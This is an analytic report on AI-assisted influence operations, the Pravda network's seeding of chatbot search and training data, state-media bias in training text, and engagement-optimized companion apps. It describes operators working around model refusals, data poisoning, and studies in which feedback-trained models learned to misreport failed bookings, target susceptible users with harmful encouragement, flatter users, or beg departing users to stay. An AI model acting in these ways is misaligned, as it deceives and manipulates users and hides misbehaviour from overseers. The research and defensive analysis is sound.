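Investigators commonly rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. It has six categories:

1. The operation stays within one community on one platform.
2. It is active on several platforms, but few real people pick up its content.
3. Its content spreads through several communities on several platforms.
4. Mainstream media carry it.
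5. Celebrities or other prominent figures amplify it.
6. It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

By this measure, most of the hosted operations did badly. Anthropic placed one of its nine cases in Category One, three in Category Two (including the LKM and Malaysian operations), and three in Category Three. Only the Central African radio operation reached Category Four. Anthropic did not rate the Russian state-media desks, but says that state outlets had the widest real reach in its report, though one matching Telegram post had only about 2,000 views.

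OpenAI's reports show a similar pattern with a few successes. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns about data centers, electricity prices and tariffs, which OpenAI put in Category One. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank whose ranking of national sovereignty favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied. The campaign used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the institute's site. Its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers, and OpenAI put the campaign at the low end of Category Three.

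OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two campaigns that reached the low end of Category Four despite attracting almost no attention on social media. They did so by placing articles on established news sites in Argentina and several African countries. Many of the African articles carried the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a University of Bergen PhD, who does not appear to exist.

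The most successful operation using a hosted model came to light in October. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes Russian operators who ran a fake research center in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. The center employed real local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

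CopyCop still has the more consistent record. Recorded Future says its stories routinely reach Categories Three and Four and have previously reached Category Five.

| Operation | Model | Main route to an audience | Category | Rated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop | Self-hosted Llama 3 (very likely) | Pro-Russian influencers | Usually 3–4, has reached 5 | Recorded Future |
| Latin American research center | ChatGPT | Local staff, fake leaks | 5 | OpenAI |
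| Central African radio | Claude | FM radio, Telegram, local news | 4 | Anthropic |
| "Manuel Godsin" articles | ChatGPT | African news sites | Low 4 | OpenAI |
| Burke Institute | ChatGPT | Telegram channels, social media | Low 3 | OpenAI |
| LKM's 70 news sites | Claude | Its own sites and X accounts | 2 | Anthropic |
| Malaysian platform | Claude | Fake X accounts, fake news site | 2 | Anthropic |
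| Chinese data center and tariff campaigns | ChatGPT | Fake X accounts | 1 | OpenAI |

The ratings come from organizations with a stake in the results. OpenAI and Anthropic look better if they caught an operation while it was small, and Recorded Future sells tools for tracking networks like CopyCop. The table also contains only one self-hosted operation, which is well known because its stories spread, so the table can't show that self-hosted operations do better on average.

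The Breakout Scale also doesn't measure persuasion. A story could count toward Category Five because a celebrity shared it to mock it, even if it convinced no one, and a Category Two campaign might change the minds of the few people it reaches. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to compare the opinions of people who saw an operation's content with those of similar people who didn't. The companies' investigators count views, followers and placements instead.

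### Better text or a bigger audience

One Russian operation came close to an experiment on whether a post's text affects its reach. The operator, whom OpenAI links to the pro-Kremlin channel Rybar, generated seven tweets with a single ChatGPT prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on six different X accounts. The most successful got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 on an account with 827. The same model wrote all the tweets, so a difference in AI quality can't explain the gap. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably explain it. Six tweets are a small sample, and some may have been catchier than others, but the gap is very large.

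The other cases fit this explanation. The radio station, the news sites and CopyCop's influencers already had audiences. LKM had a capable model and thousands of articles, but relied on accounts it had created only a few months earlier. CopyCop did better, although its model sometimes left notes in its output. If distribution is the bottleneck, giving either operation a better language model or taking its model away would change little.

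AI still saves labor, which is probably why operators use it. In the Latin American case, most of ChatGPT's work was writing internal reports for an unknown superior. OpenAI remarked that this operation and a similar Iranian one closely resembled operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under seven fake journalists' names. They also generated social media comments in batches, but these attracted little attention. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reported that none of OpenAI's first five cases rated above Category Two. The highest ratings have clearly risen since then, but human editors and employees seem to have contributed at least as much to the rise as better models.

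The quality of the model may matter more when an operation impersonates someone to people who know them. Anthropic describes a campaign linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization, an exiled Iranian opposition group, that cloned an activist's Telegram account. The operators used Claude to analyze his style from about 8,400 of his posts and then to hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know that an AI was involved. The operators also analyzed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

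Impersonating an activist in private conversations is much closer to the persuasion experiments than running a fake news site is. His contacts already trusted him and had a reason to reply, so the operators did not have to attract an audience. If the model had imitated him badly, it would have exposed the impersonation. Anthropic rated the campaign only Category Two, but its scale tracks how widely content spreads, which is a poor way to measure private conversations.

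Operators can manufacture trust with fewer resources by coordinating fake personas. In another of Anthropic's cases, an operator working for officials of the United Arab Emirates managed about 300 fake influencer accounts, along with a front organization that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. A language model can in principle write distinct posts for hundreds of such personas, but the networks often exposed themselves by posting nearly identical material at the same time. It is unclear how many real people they convinced that the views they posted were widely shared.

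### What a refusal costs an operator

The best evidence on displacement comes from a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked it to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included hostile comments from fake accounts and complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned and asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found memes and hashtags online that matched the report.

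The refusal therefore delayed the campaign by about two weeks at most. The user may have turned to another model, since the unit's other reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese open-weight models that it could run locally. Some of the memes were also labeled as AI-generated, and OpenAI's models do not appear to have made them. But nobody outside the unit knows who or what completed the plan. A person could have written it in an afternoon, because the proposal already had six parts when the user submitted it, and the final report broadly followed five of them.

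The campaign failed in any case. Its YouTube videos had at most four views each, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, which probably hurt it more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

Other cases suggest that operators use several providers at once. After OpenAI passed on a tip about repeat offenders on its own platform, Anthropic found a Kenyan operator mass-producing political tweets with Claude. Anthropic also linked the Central African radio operation to Politology, an organization descended from Wagner's influence business. OpenAI sees signs of a connection between Politology and the Latin American research center. If both companies are right, one organization has used both Claude and ChatGPT. That would make a ban by either company less disruptive, though it doesn't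 prove that a ban by one drove the organization to the other.

Dougan's reasons for self-hosting are also ambiguous. He complained that Western models were biased against Russia's worldview, not that they refused to manipulate people. He could have had the same complaint about a model with no rule against manipulation. OpenAI also does not offer its services in Russia, so a Russian operator needs a VPN and risks a ban even without asking for anything objectionable.

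For the Chinese campaigns that OpenAI exposed in June 2026, a few refusals didn't outweigh the convenience of having ChatGPT do the rest of the work well. The operators used it to write posts attacking American AI, and kept using it even though it refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. OpenAI says it can't tell why they chose an American model over a Chinese one. ChatGPT may have written better English, or these contractors may have had no local model set up.

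When a hosted model refuses a task, operators seem to move only that task elsewhere. They can keep paying for the hosted model to write, translate and edit, and do the refused parts by hand or with a local model. This limits what a developer can achieve by refusing only the most obviously manipulative requests. Refusing more of the routine work would hinder operators more, but it would also turn away honest editors and campaign staff whose requests look the same.

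The larger drawback of using a hosted model is that the provider can see what the operator is doing. The Chinese user gave OpenAI a detailed view of an operation with hundreds of staff by asking ChatGPT to edit its internal reports. Iranian operators hid behind VPNs and foreign phone numbers but told Claude which institutions they worked for. OpenAI uncovered the entire Burke Institute, a fake think tank, after investigating some promotional posts. An operator who self-hosts accepts somewhat lower quality but doesn't give a foreign company a record of the plan.

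### Why developers can't count self-hosted operations

When an operation runs its model on a private server, OpenAI and Anthropic have no prompts to read and no account to ban. Anthropic says it can no longer see an operation's activity once the content is live, and then relies on public research and other companies. A developer may recognize text its own model wrote, but if a fake news site publishes text from someone else's model, the developer has no record to match it against.

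In June 2025, Schneier (2025) predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that operators would be running their models locally within a year and that AI companies would lose this kind of visibility into their activity. More than a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic were still finding plenty of operations on their services, so many operators had not moved, or had not moved everything. This doesn't show that few had moved, because an operator who left completely would be missing from the companies' reports. A fall in the number of reported cases could therefore mean either that bans deter operators or that bans drive them to private servers.

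The published cases aren't a random sample of hosted operations either. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones. Dividing the known self-hosted operations by the total would therefore give a meaningless estimate of the coverage gap.

Self-hosted operations mostly become visible when someone makes a mistake. CopyCop's operator talked about his models in public, showed his code on television, left a model's notes in his articles and was eventually hacked. A more discreet operator with the same software could publish just as much without anyone learning which model wrote it, or that a model was involved.

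## The Pravda network and the chatbots that repeat it

An influence operation can spread claims through a chatbot it doesn't run or rent by publishing web pages for the chatbot to draw on. This could give the operation an existing audience, which most operations lack. The chatbot may be bound by non-manipulation norms and have no intent to deceive, yet still repeat a claim that someone else invented.

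The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites named after the Russian word for truth. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* describes about 150 sites, launched from April 2022 onward and aimed at 49 countries in dozens of languages. They republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers and do no original reporting. In 2024 they put out more than 3.6 million articles. According to The Decoder, most of the pages get fewer than 1,000 visitors a month.

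That low readership is one reason to think that the network is meant for machines. Another is that John Mark Dougan, who runs the separate CopyCop network, told a Moscow conference in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Stronger evidence of intent comes from a different organization, the Social Design Agency, a Russian contractor under US, British and EU sanctions. Bloomberg obtained 73 of its internal documents. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026) relays Bloomberg's report that the agency planned a pro-Russian imitation of Wikipedia for Armenia and about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to influence chatbots. At least three of the Wikipedia-like sites went online before their hosting company blocked them. The documents show what the agency wanted to do, but they may overstate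 what it could deliver, since contractors have an incentive to overpromise.

### Live search and training data

A web page can influence a chatbot's answer in two ways. In live search, the chatbot looks for relevant pages after the user asks a question, reads some and bases its answer on them. In training, a crawler archives the page, a developer adds the archive to the text a model learns from, and the page slightly changes how the model answers later questions.

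Pravda content can reach a chatbot's answers through live search within hours, often with a link that the user can check. If a developer finds out that a site is unreliable, it can block it the same day. Content absorbed in training takes months or years to affect answers, and those answers contain no link because the model isn't retrieving a particular page. The effect of training is also much harder to undo. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes a full and extremely expensive retraining as the only fix.

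### A third of answers, or one in twenty

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, caused much of the alarm about the network in March 2025. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. NewsGuard put 15 such claims to each chatbot in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone trying to produce misinformation. According to a copy of the report in the AI Incident Database, about 34% of the 450 answers repeated the false claim, 48% debunked it and 18% gave no real response.

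Seven weeks later, a second team, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), got a much lower figure. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 yes-or-no questions, using four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim, 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site, and only four did both.

Part of the difference comes from the prompts. NewsGuard wrote a third of its prompts as a propagandist might, while Alyukov and colleagues asked plain questions and requested sources. NewsGuard's malign prompts produced 150 answers, and about 151 answers across all its prompts repeated a false claim, so the total isn't a measure of how often an ordinary user would get one. Sadeghi told DW that innocent and leading prompts also drew false claims.

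The scoring differed too. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard lumped together answers that repeated a claim and answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its coding rules, so outsiders can't tell how much this raised the figure. NewsGuard also tested six more chatbots, which may have performed worse.

The 5% and 8% averages also obscure how heavily the risk depends on which chatbot a person uses and what they ask. All 34 Pravda links came from five of the 13 questions, 28 of them from Copilot and six from Grok. Copilot linked to Pravda in all eight of its answers to each of three questions. Gemini never linked to Pravda but supported false claims most often, in 13.5% of its answers, so counting links is a poor way to tell whether a chatbot has supported a false claim.

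### Questions that only one side has answered

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the pattern to data voids, topics with little reliable coverage. Their three questions about famous claims, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, produced no Pravda links. The links appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Journalists have debunked the general story about American biolabs many times, but few have written about the Armenian version, so a search mostly finds pages promoting it.

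They argue that if the network had corrupted chatbots systematically, Pravda links should have turned up in answers to all kinds of questions. They also point out that the network translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject, which is an odd strategy for someone targeting gaps in coverage.

This is good evidence that chatbots cope well with topics that journalists have covered, but weaker evidence against manipulation. A network that publishes millions of articles on all kinds of topics will fill many data voids without aiming at any of them. An operator can also create a void by inventing a sufficiently specific event, because reporters don't write about things that haven't happened. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial and that they can't rule out a campaign that targets voids.

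Alyukov and colleagues also think that people rarely ask such narrow questions under normal conditions. Only the AI companies have the data to check this, and the researchers call on them to release it in aggregate. One reason to doubt the claim is that someone who has just seen a strange rumor on social media may well ask a chatbot about it. Such questions may be rare overall but common among the people an operation has already reached.

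### Later audits

Later audits suggest that the Pravda sites are only a small part of the problem. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), tested four chatbots with 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Of the 300 answers, 18% cited a source attributed to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The other sources included state media such as RT and Sputnik and sites tied to Russian intelligence. The share of answers citing such sources rose from 11% for neutral questions to 18% for biased ones and 24% for those demanding support for a fixed opinion, but it varied little by language. A citation isn't necessarily an endorsement, though, and a question about Russia's position may call for a Russian source.

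In July 2026, the British think tank Demos published a test of five AI models on 50 claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian organization that poses as a human rights group. Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6% of answers endorsed the claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate side of a debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way. One OpenAI model cited the foundation as evidence that Ukraine was processing dead soldiers into meat products. OpenAI said it had since retired the model, which had been available only to developers.

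*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, published by the Global Disinformation Index in October 2026, reports the most recent test, which deliberately targeted data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims that mainstream outlets had barely covered. Both models repeated the claim in about 70% of their answers, including some that went on to flag or contradict it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it, or about 20% of all its answers. Mistral did so in 48% of the answers that repeated it, or about 34% of all its answers.

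| Audit | Questions | Answers | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez (NewsGuard) | 15 Pravda claims, asked three ways | 450, from 10 chatbots | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, mostly narrow | 416, from 4 chatbots | Supporting the claim | 5% |
| Maristany de las Casas (ISD) | 15 questions in five languages | 300, from 4 chatbots | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% |
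| GDI | Questions built on data voids | 256, from 2 models | Presenting the claim as true | 20% (Claude), 34% (Mistral) |

These rates can't show whether chatbots are improving, because each team counted something different. They also don't measure how often ordinary users run into propaganda, because every team chose its questions with Russian propaganda in mind. They do show that the weakness on obscure topics persisted in models available in autumn 2026.

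### Pravda pages in the training archives

Many developers take training text from Common Crawl, a public archive that adds roughly two billion pieces of web content with each monthly release. DFRLab found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in the archive in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site offers crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes the articles easy to collect.

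Forty thousand pages would still be only one in 50,000 of a single release of the archive. DFRLab's claim that they will almost certainly skew future models on subjects of interest to Russian foreign policy goes further than its evidence. On a subject that few others write about, the pages could make up a large share of the available text, but developers filter and deduplicate the archive before they train on it.

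To test which articles a model had learned, DFRLab gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentences of known articles and checked whether it could continue them. The model reproduced almost word for word an RT article about supposed American biolabs in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. But it couldn't reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Archiving evidently doesn't guarantee that a model learns the text.

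The test couldn't settle the question for Pravda, because the model's knowledge ends in December 2023 and most of the Pravda material is newer. Its results are also hard to interpret, because a model can absorb an article's message without memorizing its wording, or recite the article and still answer correctly when asked whether the biolabs exist.

Some propaganda is missing from the archive by accident. The sites of Glassbridge, a Chinese influence network, load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archived pages are empty. The operators could fix this without much difficulty.

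### When a state controls the press

A government can affect training data far more by controlling its country's media than by running a few hundred spam sites, and it can do so without thinking about AI. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) supports this claim with six studies, five of which concern China.

The first study compared a public collection of Chinese-language training text, derived from Common Crawl, with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents in the collection (1.64%) shared long passages with those articles, 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer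 who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

In the second study, commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive phrases from this state material, which suggests that their training data included it. In the third, researchers tested the effect of such text by training Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model, on additional Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and random Chinese web text had smaller effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

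A model's latest training data has an outsized influence, so this experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same articles have when developers mix them into trillions of words. The next two studies therefore looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese-language answer more favorable to China's government 75% of the time, and saw no difference on questions unrelated to China. Questions that real users had asked gave similar results.

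The sixth study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their main language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more the models favored its government when asked in its language instead of English. By the time the paper appeared, companies had retired most of the models it tested, so the team repeated the main tests on newer ones. Messing, a co-author, reports a correlation of -0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries.

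This is still a correlation, and people who write in different languages differ in other ways besides their press laws. Waight and colleagues don't think any one of the six studies is decisive. The training experiment shows that state media can cause the effect and the audits show that the effect exists, so together they make a fairly strong case. The team writes in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that it has no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence language models in the past.

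An October 2026 dataset extends the evidence beyond China. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles in 114 languages from web text prepared for training. They separated editorially independent outlets, such as the BBC, from controlled ones, such as RT. The controlled share of English-language state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

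The rise is less dramatic than it looks, partly because state media of both kinds made up only 0.2 to 0.6% of the English text. The labels also date from 2025, when the US-funded Voice of America and its sister outlets moved into the controlled category. With 2022 labels, the rise is from 33% to 82%. But the cause of the latest jump is worrying. From late 2024, pages from independent outlets fell several-fold as publishers opted out of web crawlers, while controlled outlets mostly stayed. Each publisher has good reasons to keep its work from AI companies, but together they are leaving the archives to governments that welcome copying.

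Smaller languages are more exposed. State media supply 17.8% of all Uyghur text in the collection and 7.8% of all Belarusian text, and controlled outlets account for just under 60% of each.

Li and colleagues also tested the search route, using 251 territorial disputes and four older models. When a model could consult Wikipedia, its English answers usually agreed more with Wikipedia's account of who controls a territory. When it consulted state media instead, agreement fell in eight of 16 setups and rose in two. Giving the model state media from every claimant rather than just one made its answers more consistent across languages but lowered agreement with Wikipedia the most. This result is discouraging for the idea that competing speech corrects errors, at least when all the speakers are governments.

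### What a non-manipulation norm can demand

Repeating a false claim in good faith doesn't break a rule against deception, because relying on a bad source is a mistake, not a lie. A rule against saying anything false would be impossible to follow, because on some questions nobody has published the truth.

A norm can still govern how a model treats its sources. GDI asked Mistral and Claude whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, a claim it considers false. In one answer, Mistral said yes. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's Defense Ministry, noted that every report it had found came from Russian state media, and said it could find no independent confirmation. Both models repeated the claim, but only Claude gave the reader a reason to doubt it. Omitting that a claim about a war comes only from one side is close to paltering, which Anthropic's rules forbid and OpenAI's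 restrict.

A developer can also make good answers more reliable. When asked the same question eight times, Mistral gave four kinds of answer, from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact. It could evidently give the careful answer but often didn't. Developers can fix false balance too. Alyukov and colleagues found 30 answers that contained a Pravda link but did not support the false claim. Ten of these presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one warned that the site spreads disinformation.

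Blocking known propaganda sites is the obvious next demand. The EU has banned RT and Sputnik since 2022, yet most chatbots still give users access to their content, according to a Reporters Without Borders investigation described in The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). GDI tested Claude with and without a blocklist of 191 sites. Only one answer involved search results from those sites when the list was used, compared with 30 of 34 without it. But the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 versus 13), although the sample is too small to rule out a modest effect.

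Blocking may achieve so little because other sites repost the blocked articles. Maristany de las Casas found that ChatGPT cited one RT article through an Azerbaijani site that had reposted it. Blocking the original but not the copies may even make things worse, because readers no longer see a Russian address that might have made them suspicious.

A non-manipulation norm is less useful when propaganda enters a model through its training data. The model can't disclose a source when thousands of pages it can't recall have biased its answer, and it may have no way of noticing the bias. The developer can look for it by asking the same questions in several languages, as Waight and colleagues did, and can publish the results. Such tests are needed even when developers mean well. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared four open-weight models built on the same base. The one adapted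 for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least when questioned in Russian, and the one adapted for Russian users rejected it most firmly.

Developers can filter state propaganda out of the training data, but this has drawbacks in the languages where filtering is most needed. Removing every state-controlled outlet would delete about a tenth of the Uyghur text, which is already scarce. Under the 2025 labels, it would also delete Radio Free Asia, a US-funded outlet that reports critically on China. A developer can choose its filters more carefully, but filtering only removes text, so it can't make up for a lack of independent reporting.

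## Companion apps that optimize for time spent

A developer's training can also make a chatbot manipulative, with no propagandist involved. The risk is greatest in companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, where people talk to an AI friend, partner or fictional character. Unlike the audiences of most influence operations, users of these apps keep coming back and confide in the chatbot.

### How a reward signal can teach clinginess

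The company behind the companion app Chai published a simple version of the training method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers labeled chatbot replies from real conversations 1 if the user wrote back and 0 if not. They trained a small reward model to predict that label, then used it to pick the highest-scoring of several candidate replies. Hackenburg and colleagues later used the same selection method with Llama, but their aim was to change opinions, while Chai's was to lengthen conversations. In tests on Chai's users, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of users who keep returning, by more than 30%.

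Scoring a chatbot's replies by whether the user answers causes trouble when the user wants to leave. Suppose a user writes that it's bedtime. If the chatbot says good night, the user goes to sleep and the reply gets a zero. If it says it was just about to tell them something, many users will ask what, and the reply gets a one whether they are annoyed or delighted. A reward model trained on millions of these labels can learn to score clingy replies above goodbyes, even though nobody at the company asked for that.

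Meta has used a similar signal on its own platforms. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 generations of the models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also predicted whether a user would write back within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up, and used those predictions to choose examples for further training. Seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement in week-long tests, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Engagement may have risen because the characters became better company, because they became harder to leave, or both.

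### Manipulation in simulated training

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 3 model that already had safety training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they collected new conversations and trained the model again.

Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded encouragement. When a travel booking failed, it reported success because the user couldn't see the error. On political questions, it agreed strongly with users, however extreme their views.

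The model also learned which users to manipulate. In one version of the experiment, only 2% of the users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful replies. The model encouraged those users' harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) showed no difference from the original model, so a developer who relied on average scores would have missed the problem.

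Williams and colleagues tried two obvious remedies, and neither worked well. They first mixed in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, which hardly reduced the harmful replies but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They also had a second model filter out bad conversations before training. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

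The users were all simulated, and the researchers had designed some of them to reward bad advice. Real people may be less likely to reward it, although the 2% result suggests that only a few need to be susceptible.

More recent evidence suggests that flattery often starts earlier in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each training stage. Most of the sycophancy was already there after instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example conversations, before any training on people's preferences. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

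That shifts some of the blame from users' tastes to the examples developers choose. But these were general assistants trained on prepared datasets, not on whether live users stayed, so the finding doesn't contradict the simulation. It does mean an app could end up flattering users without being optimized for engagement. Companion users may get more flattery than most, because emotional context amplifies sycophancy, according to *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026).

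### What six apps reply to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They held 200 short conversations with each app. After four exchanges they sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people independently coded the reply.

PolyBuzz answered manipulatively 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, an app designed for mental wellness, never did. The study's headline figure of 37.4% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to about 31%.

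De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the replies work. They had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion running on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Jessie's answer was either neutral or one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these endings and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

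| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies | Further messages sent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
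| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |

(A sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3% of the manipulative replies, and the experiments left it out. In the quitting experiment the neutral reply was a blander "Okay. That's all for now".)

Every manipulative line kept people longer than the neutral one. The promise of one more thing worked best, holding them for an average of 98 seconds instead of 16. Curiosity explained the effect of that line, while the others worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Many were simply being polite. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, 43% replied politely and 75% repeated that they were leaving.

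A third experiment found that the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it doesn't require a long relationship. But the participants were paid and had never talked to Jessie before, so the results don't show how the same line affects someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year.

The backlash is a weaker safeguard than it looks. People disliked it when the chatbot pretended to grab them by the arm or said it needed them, which gives companies that want to keep their customers a reason to drop those lines. But the most effective tactic caused no measurable backlash. The backlash was also measured by what people said they would do with a fictional app, and people often keep using products they say they would quit.

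Recognizing manipulation seems to help people resist it somewhat. A research summary in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026) reports that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive manipulative intent. But focus-group participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use language models for emotional support, still felt the pull of flattery after learning to spot it.

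De Freitas and colleagues leave open where the behavior comes from. Two of their results fit badly with the idea that companies produced it by rewarding longer conversations in training. Chai, which published that method, had the lowest rate of the five. The most common tactic, complaining that the user is leaving too soon, was also one of the least effective. Training on continued conversation should have favored promising the user one more thing instead.

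Some of the clinginess may instead be imitation of novels and role-play, where lovers often beg each other to stay. A character written as possessive will talk that way too. Chai may also have changed its training since 2023. Flourish's zero shows that an app can avoid the behavior, whatever causes it.

### When a bound developer drifts

OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which it finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The update flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on April 28.

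OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this seems to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and nobody outside the company has the data to confirm it, but it is close to what Williams and colleagues had simulated a few months earlier.

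OpenAI's checks failed to catch the model's sycophancy before release. The company had no test for this, and its other tests looked good. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the metrics look good.

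The norm gave OpenAI a reason to withdraw a version that its own tests had favored. A developer not bound by the norm could have kept it after seeing the same results. OpenAI caught the problem within days because the flattery was blatant. A model that flattered only a few susceptible users might have stayed in service much longer.

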